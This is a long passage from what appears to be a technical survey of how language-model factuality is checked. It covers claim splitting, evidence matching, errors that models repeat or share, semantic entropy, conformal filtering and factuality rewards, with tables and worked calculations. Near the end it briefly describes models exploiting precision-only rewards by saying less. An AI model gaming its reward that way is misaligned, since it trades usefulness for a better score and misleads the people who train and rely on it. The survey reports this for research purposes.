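Hu and colleagues measured the net effect on several kinds of text. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built to check statements against evidence.

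| Text and checker | Not split (%) | VeriScore's splitting (%) | FActScore's splitting (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

They conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and tends to harm strong ones. The evidence for harm is stronger. MiniCheck lost five to nine points on the Wikipedia claims, which were only about 34 tokens long, whereas AlignScore gained at most two points on a set of 382 claims, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The last row is an exception to the rule. GPT-4o-mini was the better of the two checkers on ChatGPT's answers, but it gained as much from VeriScore's splitting as MiniCheck did.

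Length matters as well. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues joined one to nine statements from Bing Chat's answers into a single text and told GPT-4o to split it into an exact number of sub-claims. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Statements in the text | Not split | 3 sub-claims | 6 sub-claims | 9 sub-claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
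| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single statement only made the results worse. Splitting a text of five or nine statements helped up to a point, after which the benefit shrank. Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the number of sub-claims at or below the number of sentences in the text. A text counted as unsupported if any of its statements was false, so longer texts were more often unsupported. This makes comparing scores down a column less reliable than comparing them along a row.

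A similar test with the Wikipedia claims is harder to interpret. The researchers lengthened each claim by adding the sentences before it but left its label unchanged. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting raised it by at most one point. Some of the added sentences may have lacked support, so some of MiniCheck's rejections of texts labelled as supported may have been correct.

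### The trade-off in numbers

Hu and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula:

change in accuracy = A(sub-claims) × (1 − *E*) − A(whole) × (1 − *e*)

*A* is the judge's accuracy on text of a given complexity, *e* is the chance that one search returns misleading evidence, and *E* is the total chance of an error from splitting the text and running several searches. Suppose a strong judge is right about 80% of whole texts and 90% of sub-claims, and *e* is 5%. Splitting then improves accuracy only if *E* is below about 16%. For a weak judge that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of sub-claims, *E* can be as high as 29%. The researchers did not measure either kind of error, so the formula can explain the pattern but not predict its size.

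It also leaves out how the verdicts combine. Suppose a sentence has four sub-claims, a checker judges each correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and the sentence passes only if all four sub-claims do:

- a true sentence passes = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%
- a sentence with one false part passes = 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 7%, so the checker catches it 93% of the time
- average = (66 + 93) ÷ 2 ≈ 79%

A checker that judges whole sentences correctly 80% of the time would do slightly better and need only one verdict per sentence. The balance shifts with the number of sub-claims, even though the accuracy on each stays at 90%:

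| Sub-claims | True sentence passes (%) | One false part caught (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81 | 91 | 86 |
| 4 | 66 | 93 | 79 |
| 8 | 43 | 95 | 69 |

Splitting a sentence into more sub-claims makes the checker stricter, so it catches a few more false sentences but rejects many more true ones. To match a whole-sentence checker that is right 90% of the time, a checker with four sub-claims needs to judge each one correctly about 96% of the time. This helps explain why strong checkers gain so little from splitting. If errors occur together, for example because one missing page affects all four sub-claims, more true sentences pass than the table shows.

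A test by Liu and colleagues fits this calculation. They took short but complex claims from a collection that supplies the evidence, so no search was needed, and had two large Qwen3.5 models check them. The smaller model had an F1 score of 87.6% when it judged whole claims and 83.5% with the best of three splitting methods. The larger one scored 86.2% and 85.9%. Most of the difference came from supported claims that the splitting methods rejected, because a claim failed if any of its sub-claims did.

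In a sample of 50 errors, though, many came from flawed or ambiguous labels in the test itself, so the real loss may be smaller. The test also leaves out a possible advantage of splitting, since a search engine may find better evidence with a narrow sub-claim than with a long sentence.

A program can soften the rule that every sub-claim must pass. Hu and colleagues gave each sub-claim a score between 0 and 1 and took the harmonic mean, with 0.5 as the pass mark. A text can then pass despite mild doubt about one sub-claim, but strong evidence against that sub-claim can still make it fail. If three sub-claims score 0.95, for example, the text passes when the fourth scores 0.30 (a mean of about 0.62) and fails when it scores 0.05 (a mean of about 0.17).

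Wrong verdicts do less harm when they are averaged into a score such as FActScore, because some of them cancel out. With a checker that is 90% accurate, a biography whose facts are 90% correct gets an average score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. One whose facts are 95% correct gets 86%. Both scores are too low, but the more accurate biography still scores higher. Splitting is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a particular sentence is true.

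### The best size for a given checker

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) looked for the amount of information in a claim that each checker handles best. They define atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0 and a claim with four has 2. They took atomic facts that people had written for the FActScore test and merged them in pairs to make larger claims. They also split the atomic facts further, which produced near-empty statements such as "String exists", about a poetry collection called *The String*.

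The main measure was the checker's confidence, the difference between the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False". Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88) and can be measured without knowing the right answer. When the checkers had retrieved passages to consult, Llama 3 8B was most confident with one fact per claim, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama with two, and a T5 model trained for fact-checking with four, so a single set of splitting instructions cannot suit all three.

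Lu and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. On claims from Perplexity AI, a search-based chatbot, that contained two or four facts, accuracy was on average 0.12 higher than with earlier splitting methods. On similar claims from ChatGPT, confidence also rose, but accuracy did not. Averaging the published figures over the same conditions gives an accuracy of 0.63 with the trained program and 0.74 with the earlier methods.

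A bias towards accepting claims could explain both results. On the four-fact claims, several earlier methods all scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's text and 39.2% on Perplexity's. We would expect these identical scores from checkers that rejected every claim, if 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims and 39.2% of the Perplexity claims were false. A method that accepted more claims would then score higher on Perplexity's text and lower on ChatGPT's.

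Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, later found such a bias when they tested the same program on long answers from Bing Chat. The program split each answer into fewer than two parts on average. The checker accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. High confidence is a poor guide if it comes from missing errors.

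### Matching the evidence to each sub-claim

Even a well-sized sub-claim is hard to judge if the relevant sentence has to be found among several articles. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, using 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. The rumours yielded 1,169 sub-claims when split. Human annotators read news articles from around the time of each event, judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences that justified the verdict.

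The model Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours that were either true or false. The researchers varied whether it received the evidence for the whole rumour, repeated after every sub-claim, or only the sentences that matched each sub-claim. They also varied whether it received the annotators' verdicts on the sub-claims:

| What the model received | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 0.564 |
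| Sub-claims, repeated evidence, human verdicts | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, matched evidence, human verdicts | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims, repeated evidence, no verdicts | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, matched evidence, no verdicts | 0.549 |

Matched evidence raised the F1 score by 0.06, but only when the model also had the correct verdict on every sub-claim. Without those verdicts, the score was slightly lower than when the model checked the claim whole. Repeating the evidence did not improve the score by a statistically significant amount, even with the verdicts. On two other collections, the model received repeated evidence and no verdicts. Splitting made no clear difference to the score on claims about COVID-19 and lowered it by 0.07 on a broad set of fact-checks.

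A real system has to produce its own verdicts. When Qwen3-14B did this on a smaller test set, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. It was particularly weak on false sub-claims, recognising only 31% of them, and only 28% of the sub-claims it called false were actually false. Akhter and colleagues recommend that a checker answer "unverified" when in doubt, because a wrong verdict harms the final judgment more than a missing one. But a cautious checker misses false statements. Another model in the study withheld judgment on 35% of the sub-claims and recognised only 4% of the false ones.

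Numerical claims are also hard to check because sources may give the same quantity in different units. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) tested 2,495 claims about quantities and dates. One claim was that Kenyans abroad had sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure and another gave roughly the same amount in dollars, but the model classified the evidence as conflicting because the numbers differed.

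The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B reason about each claim ten times, with or without first splitting it into yes/no questions. When they took the most common verdict, splitting raised the average F1 score only from 46.2% to 46.4%. When a trained model chose the best of the ten attempts, splitting lowered the score from 53.2% to 51.8%. The largest drop, from 40.3% to 35.2%, was on claims whose correct verdict was "conflicting".

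Chungkham and colleagues explain that some questions led the model to focus on side issues, and that ten attempts already cover different aspects of a claim, so splitting adds less. A loss of 1.4 points in one small model is weak evidence of harm, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

### What gets lost in the splitting

Hu and colleagues examined cases where a checker judged a whole text correctly but made a mistake after the text was split into claims. They found four kinds of error: omitted context, unclear references, excessive splitting, and sub-claims that changed the original meaning. Excessive splitting was much more common with FActScore's instructions, while sub-claims produced with VeriScore's instructions tended to omit context.

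Context often lies in the words that connect two facts, and splitting a sentence can remove them. "The minister resigned because of the scandal" splits into "The minister resigned" and "There was a scandal". Both can be true even if the minister resigned because of illness. Qualifiers are just as easy to lose. Liu and colleagues give the example of France's population, which is 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. If the claim omits the year and the exclusion, a checker may find a different figure in a reliable source and reject a true statement.

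Excessive splitting can also inflate a score. Magomere and colleagues had people rate the sub-claims from 25 answers. Sub-claims produced with FActScore's instructions overlapped in nearly every sentence, and some were trivial, such as the statement that a certain date is a date. If seven of ten claims in an answer are correct, its precision is 70%. If splitting adds five claims that cannot be wrong, precision rises to 12 out of 15, or 80%, though the answer is no more accurate.

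A text can also be false when all of its sub-claims are true. For example, a report might say that a regulator opened an inquiry and a bank then collapsed, when the collapse came first. A program that checks "The regulator opened an inquiry" and "The bank collapsed" will find support for both and rate the report as fully supported, even though the report gets the order of events wrong and may wrongly suggest that the inquiry caused the collapse.

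*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents MontageLie, a test built from such cases. Its source texts are literary works and transcripts of television series, each paired with a summary that serves as the correct version. A language model rearranges true statements into a misleading story and then paraphrases it. Each statement is still true, so a checker can detect the deception only by considering how the statements relate to each other.

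A shared name can cause the same problem. A biography may combine one person's birthplace with the career of someone else who has the same name. Each sentence is true of one of the two people, so a search engine can find support for it. In 2024, Chiang and Lee adapted FActScore to handle such cases and called their version D-FActScore.

In the bank example, the solution is to make the connection a separate sub-claim: "The inquiry opened before the bank collapsed." A checker can then look up both dates and find the mistake. For the resignation, the extra sub-claim would be that the scandal caused it. These sub-claims don't fit the idea of an atomic fact, because each links two events, but the error in the text is in that link.

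### Repairing the sub-claims

As a simple remedy, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the split for the four kinds of error and used its comments to revise the sub-claims. On ChatGPT's answers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitting, slightly above the 65.3% it achieved without splitting. With VeriScore's splitting, which had less to repair, the gain was only one point. On short political claims, the gain was about half a point with both splitting methods.

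*CREDENCE* uses fixed rules for most of its repairs. A program analyses the grammar of each sub-claim, splits any that still contain two assertions, and restores missing names, dates and numbers. In the Einstein example, it would find that the subject of the second sub-claim is only a pronoun and insert his name. According to Tran and colleagues, the rules reduced the share of sub-claims with more than one assertion by 47% to 100%, depending on the model and the test. However, they used the same kind of grammatical analysis to guide the repairs and to measure their success, so the figure doesn't show that fact-checks became more accurate. They also prove that asking a language model to repair its own sub-claims can create new faults while removing old ones, so they allow only one such attempt.

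A program can avoid some unclear references by giving the model more text when it splits a passage. Kartáč and colleagues supply everything from the last heading onwards. They also address a different weakness of FActScore, which is that every sub-claim counts the same. A wrong drug dose can kill an animal, whereas a wrong year for a study rarely matters. Their method, VetScore, rates the possible harm of each sub-claim from 1 to 5 and calculates:

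score = sum of *w*^2.426 for supported sub-claims ÷ sum of *w*^2.426 for all sub-claims

Here *w* is the harm rating. The researchers chose the exponent so that if all five ratings are equally common, the most dangerous sub-claims carry half of the total weight. Suppose an answer contains three supported sub-claims rated 1 and an unsupported one about a dose, rated 5. Its precision is 75%, but its VetScore is 3 ÷ (3 + 49.6), or about 6%. VetScores correlated highly with veterinary experts' judgments.

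Liu and colleagues keep qualifiers attached to the fact they modify but score them separately. Their method, TriQua, stores the statement about France as a core fact, "France has a population of 64.5 million", with the year and the exclusion as two qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, two of the three parts are correct and the statement scores 67%. VeriScore treats the whole statement as one claim and would score it zero.

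With the largest Qwen3.5 model as the checker, TriQua's scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. Scoring each fact together with its qualifiers raised TriQua's error to 9.2 points, so the improvement seems to come from giving partial credit. On the short claims with supplied evidence, TriQua's F1 score was one to two points higher than VeriScore's, but still lower than the score from checking each claim whole.

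Magomere and colleagues trained a model to split text well. Their 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 works through each sentence in four stages:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything that someone could verify.
2. It rewrites the sentence to make sense alone.
3. It identifies connections such as cause, comparison and order in time.
4. It writes sub-claims that preserve those connections.

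The model first learned from examples written by a much larger Llama model. Further training then rewarded it for correct formatting, for sub-claims that led the checker to the right verdict, and for sub-claims that another model rated clear and complete. The quality rating was important. When the researchers skipped the examples and rewarded only formatting and correct verdicts from the checker, the model split too little and did worse on a type of text it had not trained on.

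These are the averages over six sets of text, with MiniCheck as the checker for every method in the table:

| Splitting method | F1 score (%) | Sub-claims per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore's instructions | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| VeriScore's instructions | 69.8 | 8.3 |
| Four stages, no training | 69.2 | 7.8 |
| Four stages, trained | 71.8 | 8.1 |

Training raised the score by 2.6 points and put the small model slightly ahead of an untrained 405-billion-parameter model, which scored 71.1%. The gain over VeriScore's instructions was two points, and the benefit varied widely between texts. On ChatGPT's answers to general-knowledge questions, the trained splitter's balanced accuracy was 56.4%. In a similar test by Hu and colleagues, the same checker scored 56.8% on those answers without splitting them. On Bing Chat's long answers, which the trained model split into about 31 sub-claims each,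 balanced accuracy was 55.5%, only slightly better than guessing.

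## When the simple question gets the same wrong answer

Suppose a model writes a biography with a false date of birth, and someone then asks it for the date in a new prompt. If the model learned the right date but failed to produce it in the biography, it will probably produce it now, and the new answer can replace the mistake. If it never learned the date, it may guess a different wrong one. The two answers then conflict, so a checker can delete the statement or look up the date, but cannot use the model's answer to correct it. If the model learned a false date, or always makes the same guess, it repeats the mistake and the statement passes the check.

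In SLAQ, when a long answer got a fact wrong, the short answer usually did too. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treat all of these cases as gaps in knowledge, whether or not the two wrong answers match. A check that compares the two answers could have flagged the cases where they differ.

The earlier calculation for filtering a list assumed that a mistake in the draft does not make the same mistake more likely in the check. Without that assumption, the benefit can disappear. Take a draft with 80 true and 20 false statements, a precision of 80%. The model confirms 95% of the true statements when asked again, and a program deletes every statement that the new answer contradicts:

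| Errors the model repeats (%) | True statements left | False statements left | Precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 76 | 5 | 94 |
| 50 | 76 | 10 | 88 |
| 75 | 76 | 15 | 84 |
| 100 | 76 | 20 | 79 |

The check raises precision only if the model repeats fewer than 95% of its errors. Otherwise, the check confirms at least as large a share of false statements as of true ones. It deletes more false statements than true ones only if the model repeats fewer than 80% of its errors.

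### Errors that stay the same

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by asking them each question three times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, but the right answer is football. When asked who composed *The Mission*, the same model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors. The right answer is Ennio Morricone.

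They counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers matched. The share of repeated errors depends heavily on what counts as a match. One test compared the words in the answers, and a stricter one used a separate model to judge whether each answer implied the other:

| Model and questions | Repeated, by wording (%) | Repeated, by meaning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.5 | 41.2 |
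| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 62.5 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 65.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 76.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 59.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 58.8 | 22.7 |

The wording test can match two sentences that differ only in the answer, and the meaning test can separate sentences that give the same answer with different details, so the true share probably lies between the two columns. Both columns also leave out questions that the model got right at least once in three attempts, where asking again is most likely to correct an error. Some of the repeated "errors" are not false statements. For example, Llama replied three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral.

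Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Two of the four models, LLaDA and Dream, generate text by gradually filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Both failed on the same 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of these and Dream on 84, but only 67 questions were in both groups. LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time it was asked for the title of Charles Dickens's unfinished last novel, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

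Whether asking again exposes a mistake also depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt instead of the random choices, for example by shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions. They classed an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer at least 80% of the time. On Med-HALT, a medical test, overall accuracy barely changed between versions, yet models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was similarly low but the errors were mostly stable. Asking again would therefore expose many of the medical mistakes but few of the misconceptions.

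Even two versions of one model can differ in how consistently they answer. On a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, the base Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. The version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

Repetition is still some evidence that an answer is right. Wei and colleagues asked models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times and found that accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer. For o1-preview, accuracy roughly equaled frequency, so an answer it gave in 90 of 100 attempts would be wrong about one time in ten. Frequency was a less accurate guide for the other models. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, all the models overstated it.

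### Errors that different models share

A checker could put the verification question to a second model, which helps if the two models make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. If two models chose at random among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time, but real models matched substantially more often. Two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed. Matches were also more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so more accurate models may not be better at catching each other's mistakes.

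*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent errors, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

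For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. The paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively have the answers, but it is weak evidence that any of them had learned the law in question. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing independently would be right 98.7% of the time.

Models from competing companies can also share confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions from GPQA. On six questions, all four models were wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to choose it consistently. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, and some of the shared errors may come from flawed questions. Still, a second model from another company is a weaker check than a reliable outside source.

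### Revising without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review and revise their own reasoning without outside feedback. The revisions often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, and those answers are not available in normal use.

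Later results are more mixed, but revision still helps little when the first answers are good, because it can then introduce about as many errors as it corrects, as the figures from Tie and colleagues suggested.

A second attempt is more likely to succeed if the model has the fact stored. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered a far larger share of the stored facts than of the others.

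### Measuring uncertainty about each claim

A program can collect several new answers and measure how much they differ, instead of trusting just one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for detecting confabulations, its term for false answers that change for arbitrary reasons. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

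For a longer text, the method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the text.
2. It writes six questions for each claim, to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, with some randomness.
4. A smaller model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning. Two answers belong together if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other.
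5. The program computes the entropy of the groups for each question and averages it over the six questions.

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, then:

entropy = −sum of *p(c)* × ln *p(c)* over all groups

With three new answers and the original claim, there are five possible patterns:

| How the four answers divide | Entropy |
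| --- | --- |
| All in one group | 0 |
| Three and one | 0.56 |
| Two and two | 0.69 |
| Two, one and one | 1.04 |
| All different | 1.39 |

A high average suggests the model made up the claim. If the draft is wrong but all three new answers are right, the entropy is only 0.56, less than half the maximum. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a mistake the model could correct from one wrong answer about a fact it usually gets right.

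The grouping step is needed because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. But it can separate answers a reader would accept as equivalent. In one example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different launch dates for a television service and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on single-sentence answers, using six models and five sets of questions. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

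They then tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They checked all 150 claims by hand and found that 45 were false. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 to judge them directly. When the program discarded the most doubtful 20% of the claims, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with one of the direct methods than with semantic entropy.

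This procedure takes a lot of computation. Eighteen answers for each of 150 claims come to 2,700 answers, or about 129 per biography, in addition to the prompts that write the questions. The prompt for each answer also includes the text before the claim, which makes clear whom the question is about. But a mistake in that text can influence all the new answers. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification avoids this by giving the model only the question.

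### Errors that uncertainty does not reveal

If a model answers "baseball" three times and the draft also has "baseball", the entropy is zero, as it would be for a fact the model has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such systematic errors.

Darshan and colleagues measured how much this matters. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, disagreement among the three answers distinguished changing errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.927, but repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.546. Repeated errors were 66.5% of the total, so the combined AUROC is:

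0.665 × 0.546 + 0.335 × 0.927 ≈ 0.67

The method does little better than guessing on two thirds of the errors, which the overall figure doesn't show. Much of the contrast is built into the definition, because the researchers sorted errors by agreement and then used disagreement to detect them. When they instead used two measures of how much whole responses varied, repeated errors were still harder to detect for every model and question set, but the difference was much smaller, between 0.08 and 0.29.

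Some repeated errors leave a trace in the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether the answer changes between attempts and whether the model gives its tokens a high probability:

| Wrong answer | Repeated answers can reveal it | Token probabilities can reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes, low probability | Yes | Yes |
| Changes, high probability | Yes | No |
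| Stays the same, low probability | No | Yes |
| Stays the same, high probability | No | No |

In the last case, Chauhan expects that only a separate judge that does not share the mistake can help. The experiments give this limited support. On TriviaQA, the best of 15 methods had an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B's answers but only 0.68 for GPT-4o's and 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Chauhan attributes the drop to a larger share of stable, confident errors in the stronger models. But the best judge of GPT-4o's answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 0.65. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the best method did slightly better for GPT-4o than for Llama.

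Every method performed close to chance on a set of 500 unanswerable questions, and none scored above 0.59. The three models made up confident answers to 88% to 93% of these questions. A judge cannot recognise a wrong answer by comparing it with the right one if no right answer exists, so Chauhan recommends that a system identify and decline such questions beforehand.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, looked for a signal inside the model. They suppose that a fact learned from many different texts is stable, whereas a memorised mistake is fragile. Their method adds slight random noise to the numbers that represent the question. It then measures the change in the gradient, which describes how the parameters would have to move to make the answer more likely. If *g* is the gradient without noise and *g′* the gradient with it, then:

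score = length of *g* × (1 − cosine similarity of *g* and *g′*)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, so a high score means that the gradient was large and the noise changed its direction. On questions that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B answered consistently in five attempts, the method's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy.

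When the test was restricted to consistent answers, semantic entropy scored lower in four of six comparisons and higher in the other two, so it fails less completely than Liew and colleagues suggest. Their own method requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used with most commercial models. They also warn that it may flag rare but true facts, because a model may have memorised these from very few texts.

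### Deleting claims with a guarantee

A confidence score does not by itself tell a checker which claims to delete. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the cut-off from examples that people have already marked. The user sets a tolerated failure rate, α, and the method guarantees that:

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The procedure has four steps:

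1. Split each of *n* example answers into sub-claims and score them. The best practical score in the study came from generating five other answers and counting how many contained the same claim.
2. Have people mark each sub-claim as acceptable or not. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
3. Sort these *n* cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
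4. In each new answer, delete every sub-claim that scores below this cut-off and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose nine marked answers need cut-offs of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the user wants the whole answer to be correct 80% of the time. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the cut-off is the eighth value in the list, 0.70. A new answer with claims scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40 keeps the first three.

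This works because a tenth answer from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It has an 8 in 10 chance of needing a cut-off no higher than the eighth of the nine, which is 0.70, and in that case a cut-off of 0.70 removes all its false claims. A 90% guarantee would need the ninth cut-off, 0.90, and keep only one claim. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 examples, and with nine the only way to get it is to delete every claim.

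The guarantee requires the new prompts to come from the same source as the examples. More precisely, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Examples about famous politicians would not support a guarantee for prompts about obscure chemists. The guarantee also applies only on average over all prompts. If half the prompts are about famous people and half about obscure ones, a method could meet an 80% target with fully correct answers to 95% of the prompts about famous people and 65% of those about obscure people.

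The guarantee does not require a good confidence score. If the model confidently repeats false claims, the marked examples push the cut-off up, and more content is deleted. If more than 20% of answers contain a false claim with the highest possible score, meeting an 80% guarantee means deleting almost everything, true or false.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on three types of GPT-4 answers, 50 of each, and marked the answers themselves. Only about a quarter to a third of the biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. In mathematics solutions, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth. With so few examples, the share of fully correct answers varied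 depending on which answers they used to set the cut-off, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed the date and place of birth and a claim about three award nominations. It kept general statements about Valpy's newspaper, books and teaching. Filtering makes the text more reliable, but it often removes the details most worth checking.

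### The cost of a stricter guarantee

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the same filter to systems that search up to three times before answering, each time using what the last search found. They scored a claim by how closely it matched a retrieved document and how closely that document matched the question. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers contained only supported claims. After filtering with a 95% target, 96% to 97% did.

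An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, because it contains nothing false. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of 60 questions:

| Questions and target | Answers not empty (%) | Claims kept (%) | Non-empty answers fully supported (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 92.6 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 78.0 | 60.3 | 89.5 |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48.4 | 31.1 | 95.1 |
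| Natural Questions, 80% | 64.6 | 44.7 | 70.3 |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 32.0 | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 9.7 | 4.4 | 71.7 |

A stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it mostly produced empty answers. Out of 100 Natural Questions queries at the 95% target, about 90 would get an empty answer, six or seven a fully supported one, and three or four an answer with at least one unsupported claim. The score evidently did little to separate supported from unsupported claims on this dataset, so the filter could meet its target only by removing nearly everything.

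The small number of examples adds to the loss. Rehman and Yeh used 30 answers to set each cut-off. If the cut-offs those answers require are ranked from least to most strict, a 95% target selects position 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The strictest one is therefore applied to new answers, and one false claim with a high confidence score can leave most of them with no claims. With several hundred examples, a few such cases would matter less.

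The language model that wrote the answers also judged whether their claims were supported, though it could consult the reference answer and the retrieved documents. If it wrongly accepts a claim when the cut-off is being set, the filter will let similar claims through. The 95% then measures agreement with the model's judgments, which may be wrong.

### Rewarding correct claims in training

Developers can also use claim-by-claim checks to train a model to make fewer false claims. But if they reward precision alone, the model can improve its score by saying less. Suppose it could include three claims, with a 95%, 85% and 60% chance of being right. Stating all three gives an expected precision of 80%, while stating only the first gives 95%.

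To prevent this, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, used a reward that combined precision with detail and relevance. The researchers arrived at this reward after models exploited simpler versions. Over six tests, it lowered the rate of unsupported claims by an average of 23 percentage points and increased the level of detail by 23%, with no loss in overall helpfulness, so the gain did not come simply from shorter answers.

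Another option is to add a point for each correct claim and subtract a penalty, *p*, for each false one. Wei and colleagues describe this rule for scoring short answers, but the arithmetic is the same for claims. A claim with probability *q* of being right has an expected reward of *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), which is positive only if:

*q* > *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

With a penalty of 1, the model should state any claim that is more likely right than wrong, which includes all three in the example. With a penalty of 9, it should state only claims that are more than 90% likely to be right, which leaves the first. The length of its answers therefore depends on the penalty as well as on what it has learned.

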